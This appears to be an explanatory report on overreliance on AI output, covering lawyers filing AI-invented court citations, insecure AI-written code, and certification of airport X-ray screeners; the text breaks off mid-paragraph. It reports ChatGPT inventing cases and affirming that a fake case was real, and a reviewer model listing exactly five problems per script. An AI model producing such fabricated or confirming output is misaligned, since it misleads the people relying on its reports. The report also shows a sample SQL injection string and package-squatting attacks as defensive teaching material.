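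People have some insight into their own mistakes. When Pitts and colleagues asked students afterwards how much they had overrelied on the chatbot, the replies correlated with their actual overreliance at 0.36. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants were slightly more confident about their right answers than their wrong ones (82 versus 77 out of 100 on average). A teacher could use such replies to start a discussion, but they are far too weak as evidence to decide whether a particular person should approve AI output, especially if that person's job depends on the reply.

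The weakness is hard to correct. People usually accept a wrong answer because it looks right, so they remember a session in which nothing went wrong. In one of the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, access to the model cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Lessons can add to the problem. The Estonian pupils who read the full text felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely, but then rejected almost twice as many of its right answers as the control group. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers from the chatbot rose. If an examiner had only asked participants how the session went, those who met two wrong answers would have given much the same report as those who met five.

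## Lawyers and invented court citations

Most of the people in those experiments had little at stake, and many had nothing to check an answer against. A lawyer who files a brief has a duty to verify what it cites, could lose their licence, and can usually find out within minutes whether a court decision exists. Yet lawyers keep citing decisions that a language model invented. Their cases help to show whether people miss AI errors because they know too little about AI or because they know enough but don't check.

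### How a model invents a case

Lawyers support an argument by citing earlier decisions, each with a name and a reference number. *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), a judgment of the High Court of England and Wales, discusses a housing claim that cited *El Gendi v Camden*, supposedly decided in 2020. The citation included a claimant, a London council as defendant, a court and a number. No such case exists, and the number belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates.

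A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. After the opening words of a housing case, a surname is likely, then a council, then a year and a number of about the right size. Each part is plausible because thousands of real citations follow the same pattern, but prediction alone doesn't establish that the parts belong together. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) also notes that a language model is not a database of verified decisions. Language models invent names of software packages for programmers in much the same way.

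Rereading the brief would not reveal that *El Gendi* is invented, because nothing in the citation looks wrong. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who collects such cases, points out that no lawyer knows every past decision, so the only way to tell whether a case is real is to check (The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)). A hasty check could also mislead, because searching for the number alone finds a real judgment.

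Specialist tools reduce the problem by searching legal documents before they answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which such tools still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models. Current products may do better, but a lawyer can't tell from a polished answer whether it contains a hallucination.

### A count without a denominator

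Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, usually citations. The list had 129 cases around the end of May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025). It grew from 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 to 2,184 by 10 October, an increase of about five a day.

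Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves account for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

These figures don't show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. If lawyers filed ten times as many AI-assisted briefs and the share with an invented citation halved, the count would rise fivefold even though lawyers had become more careful. The figures of 885 and 587 also don't show which group checks better, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group made.

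The database also misses every invented citation that nobody caught. An invented citation enters the database only if someone looks for the case, the court writes about its absence, and Charlotin learns of the decision. The count would therefore also rise if judges became more vigilant. However, some entries record only a warning, and a few involve AI use that nobody confirmed. Still, the count shows that hundreds of licensed professionals have made an error that a short search would have prevented.

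### Mata v. Avianca

In the first well-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had practised for about 30 years but only in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of "super search engine".

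Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, uses the chat records and the lawyers' testimony to reconstruct what followed. Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, then asked for supporting decisions, and then for more. ChatGPT supplied six decisions that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca reviewed the brief's style and grammar and signed it under penalty of perjury without having read any of the cases.

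Schwartz testified that he never thought ChatGPT could make up a case. A basic lesson in AI literacy would have corrected that belief, and an examination would have revealed it. But he also searched for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, could not find it and did not disclose this. At some point he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and got the answer yes, which did not verify the case because it came from the same source as the error.

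When the court demanded copies, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had written. This time careful reading would have been enough to spot the invention, because *Varghese* starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into a complaint by another man who missed a flight because of overbooking. A longer invention gives a reader more chances to notice a contradiction than a one-line citation does.

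Castel found that both men acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after the airline's lawyers questioned them. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He did not order further education, since the firm had already arranged a course on AI.

### Ayinde and the limits of guidance

English lawyers had received several warnings before the High Court ruled in *Ayinde* in June 2025. The regulators of barristers and solicitors both issued warnings in 2023, and the Bar Council did so in January 2024. The court considered two cases together.

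In the housing claim, a trainee barrister cited *El Gendi* and four other cases that did not exist. The council's solicitor could not find them and asked for copies, which she never produced. She denied using AI and said she knew that it was "not a reliable source". The judges concluded that she had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it. If she did use AI, she already knew it was unreliable, which is what a literacy course would have taught her. The law centre that hired her did not check barristers' citations because its staff had not considered that a barrister might cite cases that didn't exist.

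In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank. He did legal research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking it. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the rest did not support the argument. One invented decision bore the name of the judge handling the application. Looking up all 45 citations would have taken two and a quarter hours, at three minutes each.

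Sharp, writing for the court, said that issuing guidance "on its own is insufficient". She called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make sure lawyers understand and meet their duties, and warned that courts would ask in future whether they had done so. The judgment doesn't prescribe an examination. It is stronger evidence that guidance can fail than that it achieves little, because it doesn't measure how many lawyers avoided mistakes because of the guidance.

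A tax tribunal had suggested, among other precautions, asking the tool not to answer if it was unsure. Sharp and her colleague did not think this would materially reduce the risk either, and called checking against an authoritative source the "critical safeguard". Such sources include the National Archives' database of judgments, which the trainee barrister could have searched online.

### A lawyer who trained his colleagues

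In Delaware, a partner who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee made a similar mistake in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees. He was leading a pilot of an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, he used the tool to help draft and condense a brief, gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the citations himself.

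In January 2026 the opposing lawyers reported fabricated quotations and false accounts of what courts had decided. The partner filed a correction the next day. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that the correction had removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. For example, the brief still cited a real decision for the idea that people who manage an organisation's affairs almost always share its financial interests. That decision is about using company money for personal benefit and doesn't include this idea.

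Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) reports that the court fined the partner $2,500 in November but did not sanction his firm. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. The court considered another course redundant for the partner because he had already completed several and led training himself.

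He would presumably have passed a written examination on AI. The training record protected the firm, much as it might protect an employer under European law, even though the lawyer in charge had skipped the check. The case doesn't prove that the training was useless, since there are no figures on how often the firm's other employees check citations or how often they did before the training.

### Fines, courses and signed statements

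Fines are usually modest. In Vaquill's count, the median sum in American cases involving lawyers is $3,000, including orders to pay the other side's fees. Some consequences are much worse. A New York court entered judgment against a client whose lawyer kept filing false citations despite several warnings, according to National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* (2026). In another case, an appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months.

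Several judges have ordered education as well. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The Straits Times reports that a law clerk had found fabricated quotations in the lawyer's first draft, which the chatbot Claude had written. The lawyer therefore knew before the course that chatbots make mistakes, but he asked Claude to correct the quotations and filed the result without reviewing it.

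Other measures require lawyers to vouch for their citations. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports more than 100 orders on AI from American judges, ranging from bans to requirements to disclose its use. Wright (2025), a Delaware order in *Dorsey v. Jones*, requires a statement identifying the AI tool and the passages it produced. The statement must also confirm that a person has reviewed those passages and that every citation is accurate and supports the point.

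Texas has proposed that signing a filing should mean vouching that its citations are not fabricated, and California's bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify citations. The federal appeals court in New Orleans considered requiring statements about AI throughout its circuit but decided against it.

American lawyers already vouch for a filing by signing it, so a separate statement about citations may add little. LoDuca swore that his filing was true without reading the cases, and he might have signed such a statement just as readily. The statement could still help a busy lawyer who means to check the citations but forgets, because it would remind the lawyer at the time of filing.

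There is no good evidence that any of this works. The software developer Willison (2025) recalls expecting publicity about *Mata* to "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, and now calls that naive. American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 to 207 in the year after the American Bar Association told its members to verify AI output. But AI use was probably growing too, so the rise doesn't show that the advice failed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) says that cheaper drafting will probably increase the number of filings, so the work of checking could grow even if models invented fewer cases.

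Researchers could get better evidence by randomly sampling filings from before and after a court adopts a rule and looking up every citation in them. They could then calculate an error rate that includes errors opponents overlooked. Because judges issued their orders at different times, courts without an order could serve as a comparison.

### Knowing that AI invents cases, and looking them up

Some lawyers still don't understand the risk. A South Carolina court described a lawyer with 40 years' experience as relying blindly on a tool he did not seem to understand, and nobody has counted how many of the lawyers in Charlotin's database knew the risk. But lawyers already had a duty to read a case before citing it when ChatGPT was released, and a lawyer who looks up and reads every decision will not cite an invented one, even without knowing anything about language models.

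Lawyers also tend to assume that someone else has checked. LoDuca trusted a colleague of more than 25 years, the law centre trusted its barrister, Al-Haroun's solicitor trusted his client and the Delaware partner trusted a paralegal. Two military analysts who review the same output face the same danger. The Straight Arrow News report *Is it real or is it AI?* describes how a federal appeals court set a stricter standard when it fined two lawyers $15,000 each and said that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation.

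How much skill the check takes depends on the error:

| Error | Example | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Varghese* | Search for the name and number together |
| The case is real but the quotation is not | The Louisiana brief | Search the decision for the quoted words |
| The case is real but does not support the argument | The corrected Delaware brief | Read the decision and compare it with the argument |

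A paralegal can do the first two checks, but the third takes legal judgement, so an examination might show that some candidates do it better than others. The examination would have to give candidates a brief and a legal database, because questions about hallucination would test only what the Delaware partner already knew.

Even that examination would show only that candidates can check citations, because people who know they are being tested have every reason to look up each case. To learn whether lawyers check citations at work, a firm could put an invented one into an internal draft without warning and see whether the lawyer removes it. Someone else would have to make sure that the invented citation never reached the court.

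## Programmers and insecure generated code

A lawyer who looks up an invented case soon learns that it doesn't exist. Programmers naturally check code by running it, but this usually doesn't reveal a security hole, because the program still runs normally.

Suppose a school wants a page where staff type a pupil's name and see that pupil's record. An AI assistant writes a line that builds a query in SQL, the language of most databases, by joining pieces of text:

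```
query = "SELECT * FROM students WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

When a teacher types Maria, the database looks for the name 'Maria' and returns her record. When the teacher types a name that isn't in the table, the database returns nothing, as it should. Then a stranger types `' OR '1'='1`, and the database receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM students WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The stranger's first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. One always equals one, so the condition holds for every row and the stranger gets the whole table. Programmers call this attack SQL injection. The repair sends the command and the name to the database separately:

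```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM students WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the name, and the database treats any value entered there only as a name. It searches for a pupil named `' OR '1'='1` and finds none.

Both versions give the right answer for Maria and for a missing pupil, so a user who checks only that the program works can't tell them apart. The apostrophe in a search for O'Brien would make the first version fail, but a busy tester could take that for an ordinary bug. The flaw is visible in the code, and someone who knows the pattern can spot it in seconds. Security training therefore has a better chance of helping here than with an error that shows only in another document, such as the cardiologist's invented approval.

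### Two early experiments with assistants

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people, mostly university students, up to two hours for a set of programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to work with an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web. The researchers then read each solution and judged separately whether it worked and whether it was secure.

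| Task | Secure with assistant | Secure without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The group with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, but on average its members rated their answers as more secure than the other group rated theirs. This resembles the overconfidence of people who call themselves AI-literate.

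The evidence is weaker than the paper's fame suggests. When the researchers pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience, student status and security classes, the assistant's effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The paper is also inconsistent about the database task, where participants could introduce the same flaw as in the school's query. In the group with the assistant, 36% wrote a query open to injection. The paper's text gives 7% for the other group, but its results table adds up to 21%. The difference between the groups is significant only if the 7% figure is correct.

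The result on security training is more relevant to certification. In the pooled analysis, participants who had never taken a security class had about half the odds of writing a secure answer (p = 0.049), which is about as large as the estimated effect of having the assistant. On the database task, participants with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 25% for the others, although the two groups hardly differed on two of the other tasks. Security classes were not randomly assigned, so people who chose to take one may have been more careful to begin with. Copying less also doesn't show that they were better at choosing which outputs to use.

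Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they gave 58 students a task in C with or without an assistant. Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, report that the students with the assistant produced only about 10% more security bugs. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, describe the same result as no significant difference, and point out that the task involved low-level memory handling, so the result may not apply to other kinds of programming. Perry's study supports this reading, since its task in C was the only one on which the assistant did no clear harm.

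Both experiments used versions of Codex, an early OpenAI model that newer models replaced years ago, so their results are better evidence about how people treat an assistant than about the code that current assistants write.

### How often working code is insecure

Measured rates of insecure AI-generated code range from about one file in eight to about half of all working programs, largely because researchers count different things. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies and retests many of their methods on current models. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) searched public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for files whose comments credit an AI tool. The other three results below come from Kadam's review and retests.

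| Code | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from GitHub Copilot, an early assistant, to scenarios chosen for their risk | Programs with a flaw | About 40% of 1,689 |
| AI-credited files on GitHub in February 2024 | Files with a flaw that a scanner detects | 12.1% of 7,703 |
| Server programs in BaxBench, a set of test tasks | Working programs that a real attack broke | About half |
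| New features for real projects in SusVibes, a set of tasks for AI agents, in 2026 | Tasks with a working but insecure solution | About 40% |

The lowest figure comes from ordinary files, many of which do nothing that an attacker could exploit, whereas the Copilot scenarios were designed to elicit insecure code. Morkonda and colleagues gave similar prompts to seven tools from 2024, and all seven wrote insecure code for some of them. One prompt asked for code that sends the user a picture from a folder. Google's Gemini and IBM's watsonx both wrote versions that display the picture correctly. Gemini's version would also send any file on the server if the user typed a path leading out of the folder, while watsonx used a function that refuses such paths.

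The SusVibes result is the most relevant to programmers who now hand whole tasks to an agent, but it is easy to misread. The share of insecure code depends on whether it is measured against all tasks or only working solutions. Suppose one agent completes 50 of 100 tasks, another completes 90, and each leaves a security flaw in 40 of its working solutions. Both agents produce working but insecure code on 40% of all tasks, but the insecure share of working solutions is 80% for the first agent and 44% for the second.

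Sources disagree on whether newer models write safer code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of samples failed security checks and newer, larger models did no better than older ones. Kadam's retest of thirteen current models found that more capable models write more secure code. His result deserves more weight because it covers newer models, but even the best agents still leave many security flaws for a reviewer to find.

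### Asking for secure code

Programmers can also reduce the number of flaws before anyone reviews the code. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, wrote specifications for 100 web applications and had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, each build every application twice. One request described only what the application should do. The other added a paragraph of security requirements, such as separating commands from user input in database queries. Automatic scanners then examined all 400 applications.

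The paragraph cut the scanners' findings by 35%, from about 20 per application to between 13 and 14, and worked about equally well with both agents. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Nobody confirmed the findings by attacking the applications, and much of the improvement was in routine settings such as those for cookies.

The same paragraph raised the number of outside packages (ready-made software that a program loads) from about three per application to more than six. It mentioned passwords and sessions, so the agents often added login machinery to applications that had no users. Serious warnings about packages consequently rose from 198 to 344. A programmer who read only the generated code would not see these weaknesses, because they were in software that the packages brought in. Twelve applications whose agents had chosen simpler packages for the same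 jobs had no serious package warnings, while 67 others averaged about five each. The agents made those choices themselves, so other differences between the applications may explain part of the gap.

A security paragraph probably helps most when an agent starts from scratch and can choose the settings. Andročec notes that hints about the likely flaw did not solve the problem on SusVibes, where agents change existing projects.

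*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied real conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024 and found that users seldom asked about the security of the code they requested. A certification exam could therefore test how candidates instruct an agent as well as how they check its work. An exam on sycophancy would similarly need candidates to write their own questions.

### People reviewing code

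No published experiment appears to have compared certified or security-trained programmers with untrained ones at reviewing AI-written code with known flaws. The closest evidence comes from reviews of human-written code. This is a reasonable baseline because the 27 software professionals whom Klemmer and colleagues interviewed said they distrusted AI suggestions and checked them much as they would a colleague's code.

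Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review 160 lines of code for an online registration form. The researchers had planted two flaws. If the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's password, unencrypted, into a log file. The program also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. Some reviewers received ordinary instructions, and the rest were told that the researchers were interested in security. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

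| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security flaws, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security flaws, with a 7-item checklist made for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

One sentence of instruction raised the share of reviewers who detected the logged password about fifteenfold, and the share who detected MD5 about threefold. Braz and colleagues report an eightfold increase, but that figure compares odds. Many reviewers evidently had the knowledge to find the flaws but did not think to use it. One who missed the logged password said they had been focusing on structure and readability.

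The checklists added no significant benefit, although both contained an item pointing to each flaw. More than half the reviewers who knew they were looking for security flaws still missed the password. Reviewers who missed MD5 mostly said they lacked the knowledge, which a course could supply, but those who missed the password more often said they had overlooked it, and a course on types of flaw might not change that.

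The researchers also reported no significant link between taking a security course and finding either flaw. Reviewers who said they actively considered security when they wrote code did better on both. The courses varied, the answers were self-reported and the groups were small, so the researchers could have missed the benefit of a useful course. Still, the result gives little support for accepting a course certificate as proof of skill.

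Braz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Edmundson and colleagues, who hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known flaws, including SQL injection. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, as one would expect if they differed mainly in how readily they report a flaw.

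### Professionals at work with an agent

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them complete a programming task with Google's Gemini. The tasks did not mention security. None of the 14 asked for secure code in their first request, although they had just discussed security in the interviews, and only two caught security problems that the task had not pointed out.

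One of the two developers was reading code that lets users edit their profiles. The program took the user's ID number from the request without checking who had sent it, so anyone could change another person's profile by entering a different number. She noticed the missing check at once. The other developer fixed the problem he had been given, then asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained. Its answer included one he admitted he had not thought of. He found it by habitually asking rather than by knowing about that flaw, and an employer could teach this habit quickly.

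The two participants who succeeded came from different experience groups, and Bappy and colleagues conclude that experience did not reliably predict performance. With only two successes, and no participant with more than five years in the job, the study could have detected only a very strong effect of experience. Some participants may also have been less careful than usual because nothing depended on the code. One said he was satisfied with the result for a research session but wouldn't be at work.

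Instructions seem to help with AI-written code too. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Serafini and colleagues altered ChatGPT's answers to include insecure suggestions, such as using MD5. Developers often trusted these suggestions, but used them less when given security prompts and guidelines. This agrees with Braz's result, and again does not show what training would add beyond a reminder.

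Researchers could test whether a security course teaches programmers to find flaws or only reminds them to look. They would randomly assign programmers to the security course or to an equally long course on another subject. Some weeks later, both groups would review the same AI-written code, some of it secure, and half of each group would be told to look for security flaws. If the course helped only the programmers who weren't told to look, a reminder could replace it.

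### Scanners and AI reviewers

Programmers rarely have to review code without help. A static scanner checks code for dangerous patterns without running it. One such pattern is a database query built by joining pieces of text. The scanner can check every change, and fatigue doesn't affect it.

Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, ran several scanners over 2,315 pieces of code from developers' real conversations with ChatGPT. The scanners flagged 114 files. The researchers read those files and confirmed 56 flaws in 48 of them, so more than half of the flagged files were false alarms.

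The researchers then asked three language models to find and repair the confirmed flaws.

| Model | Flaws found, of 56 | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45 | 43 |

That is about 80%, up from 18 of 32 for an older model a year earlier. Newer models have since replaced all three. The 80% rate is well above the 46% and 61% for Braz's reviewers who were told to look for security flaws, but the comparison is only suggestive because the code and the flaws were different.

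The figures can't show whether models are better than scanners, because all 56 flaws were in files that a scanner had flagged. A flaw that all the scanners missed could not enter the sample. The flaw in the profile page is a likely example. The page's code lacks a check but contains no dangerous pattern, and a reviewer can notice the omission only by knowing who should be allowed to change a profile.

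A detection rate alone is as inadequate for judging an AI reviewer as it is for judging a person. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked Claude Code to review nine office scripts written by three other AI tools and list at most five problems in each. It listed five for every script, 45 in total. Some of the problems were probably real, but nobody tested them with an attack. The nine scripts also included none known to be sound, so the result doesn't show whether Claude Code would list five problems in any script it was given.

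A scan that finds few problems can also be misleading. In Andročec's experiment, the scanners that read source code reported about seven problems per application in two programming languages and fewer than one in PHP. The PHP applications were not necessarily safer. Their specialist scanner found four problems in 60 applications, and no tool checked their packages. When the researcher attacked and probed the running applications, the number of findings was almost the same for all three languages.

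Scanners and AI reviewers change the skills a programmer needs. They are themselves decision-support systems, and a user can accept a false warning or trust a clean report too much. Much of the skill is in sorting the warnings, knowing what code the tool doesn't examine and reading that code oneself.

### Packages that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent package names, just as they invent court cases. Programmers install most packages with a single command, which downloads them from a public catalogue called a registry. Suppose an assistant recommends a package called `school-records-export`, which sounds plausible but doesn't exist. When the programmer runs the install command, it fails because the registry has no such package, and the programmer loses only a minute.

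If an attacker learns that assistants keep recommending an invented package name, such as `school-records-export`, the attacker can register it, since anyone can publish to the big registries, and fill the package with malicious code. The next programmer who follows the assistant's advice installs the malicious package and sees no error message. Klemmer and colleagues report that the security researcher Lanyado found assistants inventing packages, and that developers installed them once somebody had registered the names.

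Checking the registry therefore catches an invented package only until someone publishes a package under that name. After that, a programmer who finds the package there knows only that somebody published it. A lawyer who finds a case in the National Archives can be sure that it is real, because a stranger can't add a false judgment there.

A better check is to find out who published the package, when, and whether a project the programmer already trusts refers to it. A package published last week under an unknown name deserves suspicion, though an attacker could wait a year and build up a plausible history. Programmers can't see some of the remaining risk. Andročec cites a finding that a package in npm, the main registry for JavaScript, relies on average on 79 other packages and 39 people who maintain them. An employer can reduce the risk without depending on programmers' vigilance by letting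 them install only packages that its security staff have approved.

### What a certificate for programmers could test

Many of Braz's reviewers knew enough to find the flaws but still missed them, so a written exam that asks candidates to define SQL injection might not show whether they can spot it in code. A practical exam would give candidates working AI-written code with planted flaws, along with the scanners and AI reviewers they use in their job. Some of the flaws should be ones the tools miss, because a candidate who does no better than the tools alone adds nothing.

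Repairs need to be tested separately. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes "fake fixes", which pass the tests a programmer can see but leave the flaw in place. For example, a programmer might block the exact text `' OR '1'='1` but leave the school's query open to every other version of the attack. Biolo and colleagues plan an experiment with 60 freelance developers in which hidden tests check for such variations after the developer submits the repair. Their pilot with eight doctoral students produced two fake fixes without AI and none with it, far too few to compare working with and without AI, but an examiner could already use hidden tests in this way.

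| Candidate's task | Planted error | What the candidate should do |
|---|---|---|
| Review working code | A query joined from pieces of text | Name the flaw and leave sound code alone |
| Compare code with a description of who may do what | Any user can edit any profile | Notice the missing check |
| Repair a flaw | An AI-suggested repair that stops only one version of the attack | Write a repair that passes hidden tests |
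| Approve a list of packages | A recently registered name with an unknown publisher | Reject it, although it exists |
| Sort a scanner's warnings | False alarms among real flaws | Keep the real ones and say what the scanner did not cover |

Some of the sound code should look insecure. For instance, MD5 is a poor way to protect passwords but harmless for finding accidental duplicates among a school's own photographs. A candidate who rejects both uses has memorised a rule without understanding the risk.

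An exam with "security" in its title would in effect tell every candidate to look for security flaws, the instruction that raised detection of the logged password from 3% to 46%. The results would therefore not show which candidates look for flaws in their routine work. The examiner could partly avoid this by presenting the task as a general code review and planting bugs and slow code as well, although candidates would soon learn what to expect. An employer could get better evidence by planting flawed changes in the normal review queue, as a law firm could plant invented citations in its drafts.

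Before paying for any of this, the employer could add a question to its review form about whether the reviewer has looked for security flaws. The reviewers in Braz's study saw a similar instruction only once, before reviewing code that contained flaws. A reviewer who sees the same question every day, usually above code without flaws, may soon stop noticing it.

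## Airport screeners and mammogram readers: certificates that are tested and renewed

Airport security staff face an extreme form of the code reviewer's problem, because almost every bag they look at is harmless. Many airports keep them alert by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images and recording who notices. European screeners must also pass a test on such images and renew their certificate every few years. American physicians who read mammograms (breast X-rays) look for cancers that are almost as rare, but they qualify by completing a set amount of training and reading a set number of mammograms.

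### How an airport projects a threat

Suppose a suitcase with clothes and a laptop goes through the X-ray machine. The machine runs threat image projection (TIP), which works as follows:

1. The software takes an X-ray image of a pistol from its library and merges it into the image of the suitcase.
2. The screener sees the combined image, with no sign that part of it is fictitious.
3. The screener flags the suitcase or lets it through.
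4. A message reveals the projected pistol, whether or not the screener noticed it. If a screener flags a bag that has no projected threat, the message reports that too.
5. The system stores the response under the screener's personal identifier for at least 12 months.

These details come from the European Union's aviation security rules, as consolidated by the European Commission (2023). The rules also allow the software to show a complete image of a different bag with a weapon inside. The screener must then be unable to see the real bags, since the mismatch would reveal the test, and the image library must be large enough that the same image is unlikely to reappear within a year.

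Airports summarise the responses as a hit rate, their term for the detection rate. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. At many airports, a screener who falls below the minimum must take remedial training and pass an image test before returning to work.

A screener could raise the hit rate by flagging more bags. The system records flags on bags without a projected threat, but not all of these are false alarms, because a bag may contain something else that deserves a search. TIP therefore measures misses much better than false alarms.

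A screener could also score well by learning to recognise the fakes, without being good at finding real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues taught 51 screeners how to spot unrealistic images and had them rate 600 TIP images. After a correction for how the researchers chose the images, 34% looked wrong in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Such faults affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. The lesson probably made the screeners notice more faults than they usually would, so the figure may be lower in ordinary work.

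### The rules for screeners

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025), a new X-ray operator in the European Union has needed to pass three assessments since January 2026:

- a theory test or an interview with a panel
- a practical test
- a standardised test on X-ray images of varying difficulty, covering every category of prohibited article relevant to the job.

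X-ray operators must renew the certificate at least every three years. They repeat the theory and image tests, and the authority also requires either a practical test or an evaluation of their performance at work. Those who don't renew within a reasonable time, normally three months at most, lose the right to screen.

Between renewals, screeners must spend at least six hours in every six months on image training and testing. Those who spend at least a third of their working hours on the equipment may instead train on the job with TIP, provided the TIP library holds at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles. Screeners' performance is also evaluated every six months, and the results must inform their later training.

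The examiners must be independent of the companies that employ screeners and of the instructors who train them, although authorised instructors may run the practical test. This is a better safeguard than CSET's proposal for the military, under which a commander who is short of operators would decide who qualifies.

The 2025 regulation weakened the renewal rules for X-ray operators. Before 2026, renewal had to include an evaluation of performance at work, but a country can now accept a practical test instead. The six-monthly evaluations continue, and authorities may consider them at renewal but don't have to. The regulation also doesn't set a pass mark. Each country standardises its own process, so the same certificate may reflect different detection rates in different countries.

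In the United States, airport screeners must complete at least 40 hours of classroom training or an equivalent programme, do 60 hours of on-the-job training and pass a final test, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the federal statute. They have a proficiency review every year and may not use equipment until they have trained and passed a test on it. The statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also bars a screener who fails an operational test from performing the function tested until they complete remedial training.

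A scheme can test individuals without showing whether its training works. GAO (2016) recommended that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, collect complete data on its assessments of X-ray operators and analyse them nationally, and TSA agreed. Incomplete results might still be enough to identify a weak screener at one airport, but they would be a poor basis for comparing training courses.

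Image tests also cover only part of airport security. IFSEC Global reports that undercover officers once got mock knives, guns and explosives through American checkpoints more than 70% of the time, and that a similar investigation two years earlier found a 95% failure rate. These results don't contradict the 88% hit rate in Europe, because the tests covered the whole checkpoint and the failures may have come from body searches as well as X-ray images.

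### Whether practice helps with new threats

Objects often look very different in an X-ray image than they do in the hand, so new screeners have much to learn. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies as showing that screeners need computer-based training at the start and regularly afterwards to reach and keep a high detection rate.

It is less clear that the gain extends to threats they haven't practised on. According to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, screeners store representations of threats in memory during training and compare each object with them. A weapon that resembles none of these representations should therefore be harder to recognise.

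*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a simplified version of the problem. Students searched displays of letter-like shapes for a T or an O. Each letter appeared in 10% of the 150 ordinary displays. The researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained one of the letters, much as TIP adds weapons. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students became better at finding that letter in the ordinary displays, but not the other one.

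In a later experiment with 81 students, 80% of the extra displays contained one letter and 20% the other.

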